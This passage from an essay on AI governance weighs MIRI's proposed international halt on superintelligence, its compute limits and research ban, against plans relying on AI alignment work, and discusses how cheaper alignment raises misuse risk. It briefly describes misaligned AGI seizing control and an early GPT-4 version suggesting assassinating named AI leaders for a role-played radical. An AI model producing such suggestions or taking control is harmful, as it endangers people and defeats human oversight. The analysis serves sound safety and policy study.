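On this view, nobody knows how to build an aligned superintelligence, however much they spend. A law that made every developer accept a 50% tax wouldn't help, because neither developers nor regulators would know what to spend it on. The only safe choice is not to build superintelligence until somebody does know how to align it, which is close to LessWrong's limiting case of a maximum tax.

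MIRI's governance researchers have drafted an agreement to do this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could still use existing AI models.

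The coalition would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could match a banned run of 10^24 operations with an unmonitored run of less than 10^22. Without the research ban, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps home computers.

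A halt by one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but let others continue, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that some governments might defy a ban, so they want monitoring and strict enforcement.

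The halt might last for decades, but it includes research on reducing the tax. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt only when alignment researchers have solved relevant problems for years, experts agree that their methods work, and strong controls against misuse are in place. They accept that a five-year pause might also reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last much longer because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

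Scher and colleagues also admit that the halt would have serious downsides. People would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers. They think these downsides are acceptable even if the chance of extinction is only 10%, so readers don't have to share Yudkowsky's pessimism to accept the argument. But readers would have to believe that the halt reduces the risk enough to justify its downsides. It might not, because it could collapse or drive AI development into secret projects.

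The main disagreement with Greenblatt's Plan C is about whether AI can safely do alignment research. Scher and colleagues call a plan that depends on this "an irresponsible gamble". They argue that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to use. Greenblatt's plan needs systems that are strong enough to do the work but that people can still control. METR's tests partly support the doubts, because AI agents did much worse on work that was hard to verify, and much alignment research is hard to verify.

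*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* discusses a report in which two MIRI researchers compared four possible futures. It notes that their preferred option, building the means to shut AI down and then halting, seems to depend on the fewest conditions. That doesn't make it the most likely to succeed. A plan that needs two conditions, each with a 20% chance, succeeds 4% of the time, while a plan that needs four, each with a 70% chance, succeeds 24% of the time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for a halt doesn't exist yet, and propose to build up to it in stages.

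AE Studio, which argues for a negative tax, takes almost the opposite position. In *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, it agrees with David Sacks, a technology investor who became President Trump's adviser on AI, that stopping AI development is like ordering the tides to stop. It expects alignment research to give developers a competitive edge. If that is right, developers will adopt the results without any agreement, and money for coordination would do more good if spent on research. But customers reward only the parts of alignment that they notice, so developers would still need another reason to work on the rest.

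### Cheaper alignment and the risk of misuse

A smaller tax can also help people who want to do harm, because an intent-aligned system tries to do what its operator wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that both misaligned and aligned AGI could be catastrophic. A misaligned AGI might take control from people, while an aligned one might let a small group dominate everyone else. An aspiring dictator would struggle to carry out a long plan with a system that didn't reliably pursue their goals.

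They don't think the conflict is inevitable. A system aligned with everyone's interests would not help one group oppress the rest. Partial alignment might also be enough to prevent a takeover without making the system reliable enough for a dictator's plans. But they think some popular techniques probably do raise the risk of misuse in practice. The same feedback training that makes a model helpful and harmless can later be used to remove its safeguards. Representation engineering, which changes the signals inside a network, can make a model either more or less honest.

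*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a small-scale example of the problem, an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet harmless. When a tester played a radical who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI isn't known to have planned to release this version. It followed its user's stated wishes more closely than the final product does, so in that sense it was better aligned.

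Guest and colleagues also warn of a "dangerous valley", where alignment work makes a system safe enough for a company to release but not safe enough for the public. Suppose a company would earn $2 billion from a release and lose $10 billion in a disaster. It will release the system once the risk of disaster is below 20%. If the public would gain $10 billion from the release and lose $1 trillion in a disaster, the release is worthwhile for the public only if the risk is below 1%. Research that cuts the risk from 30% to 5% would therefore lead the company to release the system, even though the public's expected loss from a disaster is $50 billion and its gain is only $10 billion. Risk compensation has a similar effect, but in the dangerous valley the company doesn't have to build anything more powerful. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let regulators block releases that are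 unsafe for the public.

In the model of the two responses, misuse makes research less valuable but not worthless. If misuse ruined a fifth of the cases in which society would otherwise cope with a small tax, s would fall from 0.7 to 0.56, and each point of q would add 0.46 points instead of 0.6. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise accept that alignment techniques may be worth using even if they always increase misuse. They recommend that technical papers on alignment assess the risk of misuse. They also favour AI control and work on robustness, which makes a system harder to redirect with trick prompts.

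They think social measures are less likely to reduce one danger, takeover or misuse, while increasing the other. Less racing, outside risk assessments and clearer liability should make both less likely. Publishing a model's weights is harder to judge, since it helps independent safety researchers and spreads power more widely, but also lets more people misuse the model. Government money for alignment research is a social measure too, but it carries the same risk of misuse as the techniques it pays for.
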